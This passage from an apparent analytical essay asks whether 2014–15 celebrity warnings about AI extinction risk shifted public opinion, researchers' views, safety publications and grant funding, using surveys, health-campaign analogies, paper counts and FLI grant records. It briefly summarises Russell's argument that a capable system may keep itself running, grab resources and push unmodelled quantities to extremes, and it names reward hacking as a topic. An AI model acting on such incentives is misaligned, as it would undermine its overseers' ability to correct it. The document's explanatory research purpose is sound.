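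The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items, and published the results in *AI X-risk in the News*. About half of the people who saw items from The Economist, CNBC or CNN became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with roughly 30% for two Fox News items. Participants also trusted Fox News less. The Observatory thought that trust in the outlet, and the well-known people and professors who appeared in some items, might explain the gap, but again the items also differed in content.

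A cleaner test keeps the message the same and changes only its source. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran such a test on 2,142 Americans, using short texts about AI's effect on the environment attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of that effect by 28 points when attributed to the scientist and 30 when attributed to the news outlet. The positive text raised it by about 20 points with either source. The source affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. A scientist's authority evidently added very little for the general public, though Hawking's name might still add something, since neither source was a celebrity and the subject was energy use.

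Fear may also be less effective than people expect at prompting action. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, reports that fear and a credible message did most to raise people's sense of risk. For winning support for regulation, it gives even more weight to convincing people that regulation would work.

### Couric, Jolie and Goody

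In March 2000 the American journalist Katie Couric had a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, on NBC's *Today* show as part of a colon cancer campaign. *The impact of a celebrity promotional campaign* (Cram, Fendrick and colleagues, 2003) found that colonoscopies then became more frequent. Among 400 doctors who performed the procedure, the average rose from 15.0 a month to 18.1. In a health plan with 44,000 adult members, the rate rose from 1.3 per 1,000 members a month to 1.8. After the researchers allowed for the existing trend, the higher rate lasted nine months.

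Mammograms and prostate cancer tests did not increase in the same health plan, so a general enthusiasm for screening is an unlikely explanation. Many of the people who responded probably stood to benefit. According to AuntMinnie's *'Katie Couric effect' raises colon screening rates*, Cram and colleagues noted that fewer than half of Americans had the colon cancer screening that guidelines recommended, and that health fairs and earlier media campaigns had done little to raise that share.

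The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the New York Times on 14 May 2013 that she had tested positive for a mutation in BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer, and had had both breasts removed as a precaution. Desai and Jena (2016), in *Do celebrity endorsements matter?*, used the insurance claims of 9.5 million American women to compare BRCA testing in the 15 business days before and after her article. They then subtracted the change over the same weeks of 2012, when there was no such article. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any seasonal pattern that repeats from year to year. In daily tests per 100,000 women, the calculation is:

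(1.13 − 0.71) − (0.55 − 0.58) = 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45

That is a 64% increase, or about 4,500 extra tests nationally in 15 days, at a cost of $13.5 million. Testing stayed above its earlier level for the rest of 2013.

It is less clear that the right women came forward. The overall rate of mastectomies did not change, and medwireNews (2016) reports that the share of tested women who had one within 60 days fell from 10% to 7%. If 100 tests a month became 150, the number of operations would go from 10 to 10 or 11, so nearly all of the extra tests would have led to no extra surgery. Desai and Jena concluded that the extra tests probably did not find new mutations that called for surgery. However, 60 days is a short time to decide on a mastectomy, and *Longer term effects of the Angelina Jolie effect* (Evans, Wisely and colleagues, 2015) found that preventive mastectomies did increase among mutation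 carriers and other high-risk women. A negative result can also be valuable to a worried woman.

A British case had a larger effect. The reality television star Jade Goody learned in August 2008 that she had cervical cancer, and died the following March at 27. According to *The Angelina Jolie effect*, over 400,000 additional women in England went for screening in the year from mid-2008, and the response was strongest among those close to Goody in age or circumstances. Screening had been declining gradually for years, but *The impact of Jade Goody's diagnosis and death* notes that it stayed at the higher level in 2009–10.

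### Why patients responded

Doctors already offered the tests, so none of these women had to persuade anyone of a new theory. The listener only had to make an appointment. The BRCA tests cost about $3,000 each, but the women in Desai and Jena's data had insurance. A celebrity can remind people of something they already half meant to do, and make it feel relevant to them, even if they have little faith in celebrities' medical knowledge. *Biological, psychological and social processes that explain celebrities’ influence* cites a survey of 1,552 Americans in which only 24% of parents placed even "some trust" in what celebrities told them about vaccine safety.

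The Jolie study contains a small test of this explanation, because her article described two actions, testing and surgery. Testing, which was quick and easy, rose within days. Surgery, which is serious and irreversible, did not rise across the insured population, though Evans and colleagues found an increase among women who already had a strong medical reason to consider it.

By comparison, the warnings gave ordinary listeners almost nothing to do about superintelligence. Similar messages have had the same problem since. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people find nothing in it that relates to themselves. They work for campaigning and policy organisations that want such mobilisation, which gives them reason to examine failures closely but also a professional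 interest in recommending a new approach.

### Professors and foundations

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how AI researchers react to arguments about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and 111 answered. Each read one randomly assigned short passage: Russell on the risks of AI, Bill Joy's essay of 2000, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading.

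Concern rose slightly, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming passages had about the same effect as the Wired article. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Field also cites interviews by the researcher Vael Gates, in which machine learning researchers preferred technical material by people from their own field. This gives reason to doubt that Hawking, a physicist, or Musk, a car maker, would have impressed them.

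But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Because their answers varied so much, simply comparing two groups of that size gives a margin of error of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, while the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments shifted public opinion by less than 0.3. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading reduces the margin, but the margin would have to shrink by almost two-thirds for the experiment to detect an effect that small. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, whereas the warnings were in the news repeatedly over nine months.

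Averages may be the wrong measure of the warnings' effect. If there were 5,000 AI researchers and the warnings persuaded 1% of them to work on safety, those 50 people would have been a large addition to a tiny field, yet a sample of 87 would contain about one of them. Field's result therefore doesn't show that the warnings influenced no researchers.

Couric's and Jolie's influence on patients does not show that the warnings led researchers to change topic. A professor who changes topic commits years of work, usually including students' work, to problems that colleagues may not value and funders may not support. Hawking's BBC interview did not name a technical problem to work on. The 2015 open letter came with a list of problems, and Musk offered money to fund work on them. If researchers respond at all like patients, we would expect few to change topic before January 2015 and more to do so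 afterwards. But the letter and the grants could produce that timing whether or not the warnings contributed.

Signing the letter was much more like booking a test. It took a few minutes and little effort, so Hawking's and Musk's fame could easily account for many of the thousands of later signatures. Their fame is a less likely explanation for the first 70 or so signatories, who signed within days of a conference that many of them had probably attended or heard about from colleagues.

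A foundation is even harder to compare with the public. Desai and Jena could average over 9.5 million women, so it did not matter why any particular woman took the test. A foundation's staff may spend months weighing causes against one another, but a few people make the final decision, and their reasons can determine where millions of dollars go.

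## What surveys and publication counts show about AI researchers

Surveyors can email most of the people who publish at the main AI conferences, and researchers' papers are a dated record of what they worked on. Both kinds of evidence should be better than anything available for the general public. Their main weakness is timing, because the most useful survey questions date from 2016 and papers often appear a year or more after the work began.

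### The surveys nearest the warnings

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012–13, shortly before the warnings began in May 2014. They asked mainly when machines would match people, but also whether the result would be good or bad for humanity. They described a machine that could do most jobs about as well as a typical person, whereas *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), based on a 2016 survey, asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A researcher could reasonably find the second kind more worrying, so different answers in the two surveys would not show that anyone had changed their mind. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni also polled AAAI fellows in 2016, but he asked when they expected superintelligence, which doesn't show how worried they were.

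The poll closest in time to the warnings was small and informal. *Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry* (2015), an article in the newsletter of the University of Georgia's AI institute, reports answers from just over 70 students, staff, alumni and associates. The institute emailed them early in 2015, after Gates's comment. Of those who answered, 32% thought AI would at some point pose a significant threat to human existence, 66% thought it was already worthwhile to fund research into AI's possible negative effects on society, and 93% expected AI to be beneficial on the whole.

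Eleven of the respondents were current or former faculty members. Nine of them did not think AI would threaten human existence, and six thought superintelligence would never exist. Yet seven of the eleven thought research into negative effects was worthwhile, about the same share as among all respondents. One changed answer would move these results by 9 percentage points, so they are weak evidence of what AI professors think. They do show that a researcher could reject Musk's and Hawking's warnings and still support the research.

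The newsletter's editors wrote that alarming articles about Musk, Hawking, Bostrom, Gates and others had prompted the poll of the AI department's own people. They also thought AI had become noticeable in 2014 for other reasons, such as speech recognition in consumer products and Google's and Facebook's purchases of AI companies.

The first large survey with questions about safety ran in May and June 2016, more than a year after Gates's comment. Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied (21%). The invitation did not mention the subject, so researchers with strong views about AI risk had no special reason to respond. Those who replied had fewer citations than those who didn't and had spent less time in the field (an average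 of 8.6 years against 11.1), but Grace and colleagues considered the differences small.

FLI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, a large US funder, helped to fund the survey. The survey was one of the activities that people around FLI paid for after 2014, though this funding is no reason to distrust the answers.

### Russell's argument

Some participants read an argument that Stuart Russell had published in 2014, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces. Russell was worried about machines becoming very good at making decisions, not about them becoming conscious. He argued that a system chooses whatever actions best achieve the objective people give it, and that people find it very difficult to write an objective that captures everything they value. He added that almost any objective gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to keep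 itself running and acquire resources, since both help it finish its task.

Russell put the problem in mathematical terms. If a system controls n quantities but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is less than n, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, an AI that runs a factory might control output, energy use and pollution (n = 3), but have an objective that mentions only output (k = 1). If every extra 100 units of pollution allow one more unit of output, the AI will pollute as much as it can, because its objective doesn't include pollution, even though its owners care about it. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

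AI Impacts asked the same questions about this argument in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the argument point at an important problem?** | | |
| Not a real problem | 11% | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 9% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 32% |
| Important or very important | 34% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 13% |
| **How valuable is it to work on it today?** | | |
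| Less valuable than other AI problems | 63% | 30% |
| As valuable | 28% | 39% |
| More valuable | 8% | 31% |

By 2016, seven in ten researchers accepted that Russell had found a problem of at least moderate importance, but most thought it was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems. Andrew Ng had taken much the same position a few months earlier. A researcher who holds this view is unlikely to change topics because of a warning.

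The answers in the 2016 column may be the result of eighteen months of publicity, but researchers might have given much the same answers in April 2014. Russell's text did not exist then, and nobody had asked researchers about anything like it, so there is no earlier result to compare. AI Impacts also presented the argument under the name of Russell, a computer scientist, and a researcher who had dismissed Musk's talk of a demon as nonsense could still have agreed with all of it.

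### Support for safety research

In a second question, unrelated to Russell, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. It defined this research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable, and gave some examples.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the answers from the first three rounds of the survey. AI Impacts published a fourth round in September 2026 under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives that round's main results.

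| When researchers answered | Respondents to the whole survey | Wanted society to give safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 49% |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 68% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 72% |

The figure for 2016 varies slightly between publications, and the percentages that Grace and colleagues originally published add up to 47%. AI Impacts asked only some participants the safety question, and 167 people answered it in 2016, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. The rise of nearly 20 points by 2022 is well outside that margin, but the small rises since then could easily be due to chance or a change in who responded. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest round because those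 companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its sample from.

Most of the increase may have come quite early. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, which also found that 68% wanted more priority for safety. But it defined safety more broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Hardly any engineer opposes robustness, so some who said yes in 2019 might have said no to AI Impacts' question.

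The percentages also have a changing baseline, because each AI Impacts survey asked whether safety should have more priority than it had at the time. There was much more safety research in 2023 than in 2016, so a researcher who wanted the same total amount in both years might have answered "more" in 2016 and "about the same" in 2023. Support grew anyway, which suggests that opinion shifted more than the table shows.

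No survey had asked this question before May 2014, and the series began only after the two years that followed. It therefore can't show whether the warnings raised support during those years from, say, 30% to 49%, or whether support was already at 49%. Every change in the table came after 2016, when the warnings were at least sixteen months old and much else was happening in AI.

Other answers from the same surveys help a little in explaining the later rise, because two obvious explanations fit badly:

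- **Human-level AI seemed closer.** Between 2016 and 2022 the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, while support for safety research rose by nearly 20 points. In the next year the date moved forward by 13 years, to 2047, and support rose by 2 points.
- **Researchers became more afraid of a catastrophe.** The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely good outcome did fall, from 20% to 10%, so they may have become less hopeful.

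In the latest round, however, the median answer to a more direct question about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few researchers moving from 5% to 10% can double the median.

The mix of researchers probably also changed between 2016 and 2022. Half of the 2016 respondents had been in the field for six years or less, and the field was growing quickly, so many who answered in 2022 would have joined after the warnings. The rise could therefore have come from newcomers who had always thought safety was a normal part of AI, with few older researchers changing their minds. The warnings could still have had a delayed effect, through students who read about Musk or Hawking in 2014 and published their first papers years later. But Bostrom's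 book, the open letter and professors' lectures could have influenced students in the same way, and the surveys can't separate these effects.

Researchers can want more safety research without being mainly worried about superintelligence. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. Researchers also disagree about whether AI should slow down. In December 2024, 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 34% said faster progress would.

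### What researchers said in public

Researchers were much blunter when journalists asked them about the celebrities. Within days of Gates's answer on Reddit, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) collected replies from LeCun, Bengio and the two founders of Vicarious, an AI company Musk had invested in. According to the article, Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence. LeCun called Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". One of the experts said machines were far from even the intelligence of a mouse.

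The Popular Science writer concluded that genuine AI researchers did not expect superintelligence to take them by surprise, and asked why anybody should listen to Gates instead. He had not chosen the researchers for their opinions, so their replies are more useful than replies from known sceptics would be. LeCun and Bengio objected to the idea that the danger was near and to the way Musk had described it. They were not rejecting research on keeping AI safe, since both had signed the 2015 open letter a few weeks earlier.

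The blogger Scott Alexander found the same mixture when he reviewed prominent AI researchers' public statements. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, quotes his conclusion that the sceptics and the worried researchers held nearly the same position. Both thought that "a couple of bright people" should start on the early parts of the problem, and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, welcomed this conclusion. But Alexander included only eminent researchers who had made strong statements, so his review probably omits those who thought the subject too silly to discuss. Researchers could also support such a small effort while thinking the problem unimportant.

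Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz replied more formally in October 2015 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. Public statements about the threat to humanity gave them a reason to write, but they concentrated on nearer problems, including software errors, cyberattacks and systems that follow instructions too literally. The last problem overlaps with Russell's argument. Both men had been involved in the subject before the article, Horvitz since at least the AAAI panel of 2008–09, so the warnings can hardly have introduced him to it.

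### The "Luddite" charge

The most hostile reply came from outside the field, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours new technology. In December 2015 it published a report accusing people who warned about AI of "Luddite-induced paranoia". The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machines in the early nineteenth century. ITIF named Gates and Musk among modern Luddites.

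Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, answered on Christmas Eve. By their account, ITIF's president Robert Atkinson had made three claims about AI:

- the people promoting research on beneficial AI were opponents of the technology
- an arms race in autonomous weapons was nothing to worry about, and trying to prevent one would harm the field and national security
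- long-term safety research was unnecessary and might reduce funding for AI

Russell and Tegmark called the first claim bizarre, pointing out that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda in two open letters and that Musk had landed a rocket only days earlier. They added that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, founders of the study of computing and control, had also seen that superhuman machines could cause problems. They compared the researchers who wanted a weapons ban with the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons without damaging their fields. They replied to the third claim that the hardest questions might take decades to answer, so it made sense to start even if superhuman AI was decades away.

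Their figure of "thousands" of researchers is uncertain because the January letter's total includes people who had never worked on AI. Anyone could sign it online, as the University of Georgia newsletter noted. They also pointed out that AI had received more investment than ever since the debate began, including the $1 billion for OpenAI. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because progress in deep learning was attracting that money anyway, and investment could have grown even faster without talk of extinction. Still, if the warnings scared investors off, the effect was too small to notice.

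The dispute shows one drawback of the celebrities' involvement. Russell had written a technical argument about objectives, but he had to use part of his reply to defend Bill Gates. However, ITIF also attacked the researchers' letters, including the one on autonomous weapons, and might have done so without Gates or Musk. Because its report came from a think tank, it is also weak evidence of whether the warnings put AI researchers off.

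### Backlash or occasion

Researchers' irritation with the celebrities is easy to find, but the warnings would have backfired only if researchers had also rejected safety research, and such rejection is much rarer. In a 2016 AI Impacts survey, only about 11% of respondents wanted society to give safety research less priority, and about four times as many wanted to give it more.

In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2022, 59% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and in 2023, 55% did. In the same surveys, about 70% wanted more safety research. If the people who answered each question were typical of the whole group, at least a quarter of researchers both attributed the concerns largely to misunderstandings and wanted more safety research.

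Alternatively, the warnings may have given researchers an occasion to speak. The Georgia poll, the interviews in Popular Science and the article by Dietterich and Horvitz probably came about at least partly because famous people had made AI risk a news story. A magazine would have had little reason to ask LeCun about demons and nuclear weapons if Musk had not mentioned them. But the researchers mostly used the occasion to say what they already believed, and several of them believed Musk was exaggerating.

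On balance, the public record fits the second possibility better than a serious backlash. But it would miss students who decided in 2015 to avoid AI safety because it sounded like a Hollywood plot, since they would not have published their reasons. If there were many such students, we would expect safety research to have grown slowly, or at least more slowly than the rest of AI.

### Counting papers

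Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a significant increase in AI safety research since 2015. An effect of the warnings might begin then, so it matters what Juric and colleagues counted.

They divided the field into topics, wrote a search query for each, and adjusted the queries until about 90% of a sample of the results belonged to the topic. Some queries relate much more closely than others to anything Hawking or Musk had warned about.

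| Topic | Words that a paper had to contain | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | "AI ethics", "machine ethics", "friendly AI", or "superintelligence" together with "risk", among others | Steady from 2003, steep from 2010 |
| AI policy | "AI policy" or "AI governance" | Almost none until 2018 |
| Interpretability | "interpretable" or "interpretability", together with "artificial intelligence" | The largest source of growth |
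| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" | Strong |
| Value alignment | "value alignment" or "alignment problem", together with "artificial" and "ethics" | Strong, from very little |
| Interruptibility | "interruptibility" or "corrigibility", together with "AI" and "risk" | Small, just emerging |

Interpretability research tries to make a system's decisions understandable to people. A hospital may want this because doctors won't trust a program that can't explain a diagnosis, whether or not anyone is worried about superintelligence. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in December 2013, five months before Hawking's article, so papers using it were bound to become more common in the following years.

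The topics closest to the warnings are value alignment (giving AI systems goals that match human values) and interruptibility (making sure people can stop or correct them). Juric and colleagues found that value alignment had grown suddenly from near obscurity. Interruptibility and reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, received less attention than other topics. Juric and colleagues thought that near-term uses of AI in areas such as medicine and transport caused most of the growth in the larger topics.

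Their lists of journals and keywords also suggest that the count included much ordinary applied AI. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249. Common keywords included "forecasting" (1,289 papers), "decision trees" (1,017) and "fuzzy systems" (929), all of which have long been part of applied AI. A 90% success rate means that nearly all the papers classed as interpretability research were about interpretability, not that they were written to help keep powerful systems under human control.

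Two dates also cast doubt on the warnings' influence on researchers. The number of papers on AI ethics had already been rising rapidly since 2010. Musk suggested regulation in October 2014, but there was hardly any academic work on AI policy until 2018. Researchers responding directly to him would presumably have started with regulation, the one thing he had proposed.

The publication counts also miss some research. Juric and colleagues acknowledge that much safety work appeared only in preprints, blog posts and comments, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its work. A few dozen people who took up safety work and wrote mainly on blogs would barely appear in Scopus, and they are the kind of people the warnings were most likely to have recruited.

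### Everything grew after 2015

Growth in the number of safety papers shows a shift toward safety only if it outpaces the growth of AI papers overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers published 20 safety papers in 2014 and 60 in 2017, while all AI papers rose from 2,000 to 6,000. Safety papers would have tripled but remained 1% of the total, and whatever made AI grow could explain the increase. Juric and colleagues did not make this comparison.

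The rest of the field was growing quickly. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) counted 527 AI papers from 2008 in its sample, 1,475 from 2016 and 2,085 from 2017, a 41% rise from 2016 to 2017. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compared five branches of AI and found that publication sped up markedly in all of them after 2015. It suggests that the causes were deep learning, larger amounts of data and freely available datasets. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, 67% of researchers said machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their career than in the first.

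The best comparison is with a subject that no celebrity had warned about, software engineering for AI, which studies how to build, test and maintain programs that contain machine learning. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (2021) found no papers on it from 2013 or 2014, 4 from 2015 and 102 from 2019. The number roughly doubled every year, far faster than computer science publishing in general grew. An interrupted time series with a break at the end of 2014 would falsely show that the warnings had a very large effect on this field. The field grew because companies had started putting machine learning into products and their engineers had run into problems. A similar rise in safety papers could have the same explanation.

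Research on self-driving cars is an example closer to safety. *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found 5 papers on AI and the safety of autonomous vehicles from 2012, none from 2013, and continuous growth from 2014. The total was only 59, so a few papers make a large difference to the trend. The rise began in the same year as the warnings, but the arrival of cars on public roads is a much better explanation for it.

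Some safety research, such as work on safety cases, did not grow in those years. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) selected 112 studies relevant to safety cases for AI and found that their number was low and stable until 2020, then grew modestly, and rose sharply only from 2024. Engineers in other industries had long used safety cases, so researchers who wanted to make AI safer in 2015 could have adopted them then, but very few did.

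### Lag and labels

Papers also appear too slowly to be matched with events by year. Grace and colleagues, for example, collected survey answers in the spring of 2016 and released their paper in May 2017. Their survey of October 2023 reached a journal in October 2025, and AI Impacts published the answers from December 2024 in September 2026. Machine learning conferences are faster than journals, and preprints are faster still, but researchers still have to learn a new subject and get some results before they can write a paper.

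A researcher who changed topic the day after hearing Musk in October 2014 would probably have published in late 2015 at the earliest, and more likely in 2016 or 2017. Most papers dated 2015 must therefore have come from projects that were under way before the warnings or soon after them. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a long survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy that Juric and colleagues cite, came out in December 2014, the same month as Hawking's BBC interview, so it can't have been a response to him. If the increase began in 2015, its first year is better evidence that the field already existed than that the warnings drew new researchers into it.

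Relabelling makes the counts even harder to interpret. A computer scientist who had spent ten years proving that aircraft software was free of certain errors could, after 2015, describe the next paper as "AI safety" without changing the work. Researchers have good reasons to do this when a label becomes fashionable or a new grant programme uses it. The paper would then appear in a search for "AI safety" or "safe AI", two of the phrases Juric and colleagues used, and the field would seem to have gained a researcher. If the warnings made the label respectable, they could have increased the count considerably with very little change in research.

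Relabelling can matter in the longer run, because a shared name helps people with similar interests find each other, and students look for supervisors by topic. But it matters much less than persuading somebody to start work on a new problem. To tell the two apart, one would have to find individual authors who published on something else before 2014 and on controlling AI systems afterwards. Their publication lists would show roughly when they switched but not why, since by the summer of 2015 a researcher might have switched because of what Musk had said or because Musk was paying for the work.

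## What grant records show

Grant records are more exact than surveys or publication counts. They give dates, amounts and recipients, and one funder later asked which projects would have happened anyway. But they mostly show the effect of Musk's $10 million rather than of his warnings.

### From the pledge to 37 projects

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its call for proposals on 22 January 2015, a week after Musk pledged $10 million. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), FLI planned to spend about $6 million of this in the first round. Research projects could receive roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and a centre for AI policy up to about $1.5 million. FLI expected about half of the money to go to computer science and the rest to policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

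The call repeats, almost word for word, the passage about "the biggest event in human history" from Hawking's warning in The Independent, but it names neither Hawking nor Musk. The open letter had left that passage out.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to fund research that would "otherwise go unperformed". It told applicants that the projects it was looking for would generally be poor candidates for support from company laboratories, the US National Science Foundation or the US military research agency DARPA. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time. It didn't require earlier publications on the subject, because it hoped to attract newcomers.

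To enter the first stage, a researcher only had to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short draft budget and a CV by 1 March. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported about 300 applications asking for a total of about $100 million, or some $330,000 each on average. Expert reviewers chose roughly the strongest quarter, and FLI invited those applicants to send full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts then reviewed the proposals, and a panel of scientists met in late June to rank them and settle the budgets.

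On 1 July 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced that 37 teams had won about $7 million in grants (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). About one in eight applicants succeeded. FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015) lists 1 September as the payment date and August 2018 as the end of the longest grants.

Three hundred applications in less than six weeks is good evidence that researchers were willing to work on the subject if somebody paid them. It is much weaker evidence that Musk or Hawking had changed researchers' minds, since $6 million would attract applications in most fields and a 500-word application takes only an afternoon to write. Open Philanthropy, which contributed to the programme, thought that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between the two rounds, perhaps because the grants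 were small for the effort involved. It also thought that deep learning, the part of AI that was advancing fastest, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

### Who received the money

Musk's share of the first round was at most $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. But *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015), which began by asking what Hawking, Gates and Musk had in common, described the whole $7 million as part of Musk's gift. The Future of Life Institute's current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists a lower first-round total of $6.5 million, without explaining the difference.

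By far the largest grant was $1.5 million for a strategic research centre under Bostrom, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The Future of Humanity Institute and CSER shared the grant, so more than a fifth of the money went to two of the four institutes that Hawking and his co-authors had recommended in May 2014. Of the other two, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received a smaller grant and FLI ran the programme. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the $1.5 million grant would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human machines.

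This is roughly what we would expect if an existing network was behind both the warnings and the activity that followed. Siegel reported that Russell and Francesca Rossi, the president of the main international AI conference, were on FLI's scientific advisory board when Musk made his gift. Both won grants, as did Dietterich, who had told reporters in January that the gift would jump-start research. But Open Philanthropy's staff attended the panel's final meeting and thought it judged proposals on their quality, favouring neither mainstream academics nor people already in AI safety. Many winners came from ordinary university departments, with projects on topics such as liability for accidents, detecting when a program is about to fail, and getting AI systems to explain their decisions.

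### How much the field grew

In 2015 Open Philanthropy put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. A couple of newer organisations also worked on AI risk, but these two did nearly all of the work. The increase is then easy to estimate:

- Before the grants: $1 million + $1 million = $2 million a year
- The grants: $7 million over three years, or about $2.3 million a year
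- Increase: 2.3 ÷ 2, or about 115%

Even with the lower total of $6.5 million, the increase is about 108%. One round of grants was enough to more than double the field's yearly budget, mainly because the field was so small. The comparison is rough because the programme also paid for work on jobs and autonomous weapons, which neither institute mainly studied.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives a more careful estimate of funding for organisations working explicitly on the risks of superintelligence. It counts money in the year researchers spent it, not the year a donor announced it.

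| Year | Estimated spending | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $1.53 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $3.28 million |

University finance offices take months to release a grant, so the estimate assumes that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their money in 2016. If that is right, spending nearly doubled in 2015 before Musk's gift had paid for any research. Most of that year's growth came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and from the first few safety researchers at companies. The warnings may have helped the institute raise money, but Bostrom's book may have helped too.

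FLI's grants mattered more in 2016, when they would have provided about $2.4 million (37% of $6.5 million), or up to three-quarters of that year's growth in spending. The true share is probably lower, because the estimate leaves out work on near-term policy, some of which FLI paid for. Company salaries also exaggerate the growth, because several researchers moved from non-profits to DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised spending without adding anyone to the field.

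Musk was the main donor only briefly. Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $500,000 in 2016 and then $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*. It also gave $5,555,550 over five years to help Russell start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Together, the two longer grants come to about $2.4 million a year, as much as FLI was paying all 37 teams.

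### Open Philanthropy's evaluation

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became involved while FLI was still reading applications. Its programme officer Howie Lempel reviewed the first-round proposals with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising projects unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and after the panel's meeting it settled on $1,186,000. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the award to August, after FLI had announced the winners.

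The extra money also helped with a problem caused by the timing of Musk's $6 million, which came in three yearly installments of $2 million. If FLI spent the first installment entirely on one-year projects, it would have no commitments left for the other $4 million. To use the full sum, it needed almost every project to run for three years, but many applicants had asked for one or two. Lempel helped spread the budgets of about ten projects over a longer period, and Open Philanthropy's money could cover short projects without this difficulty.

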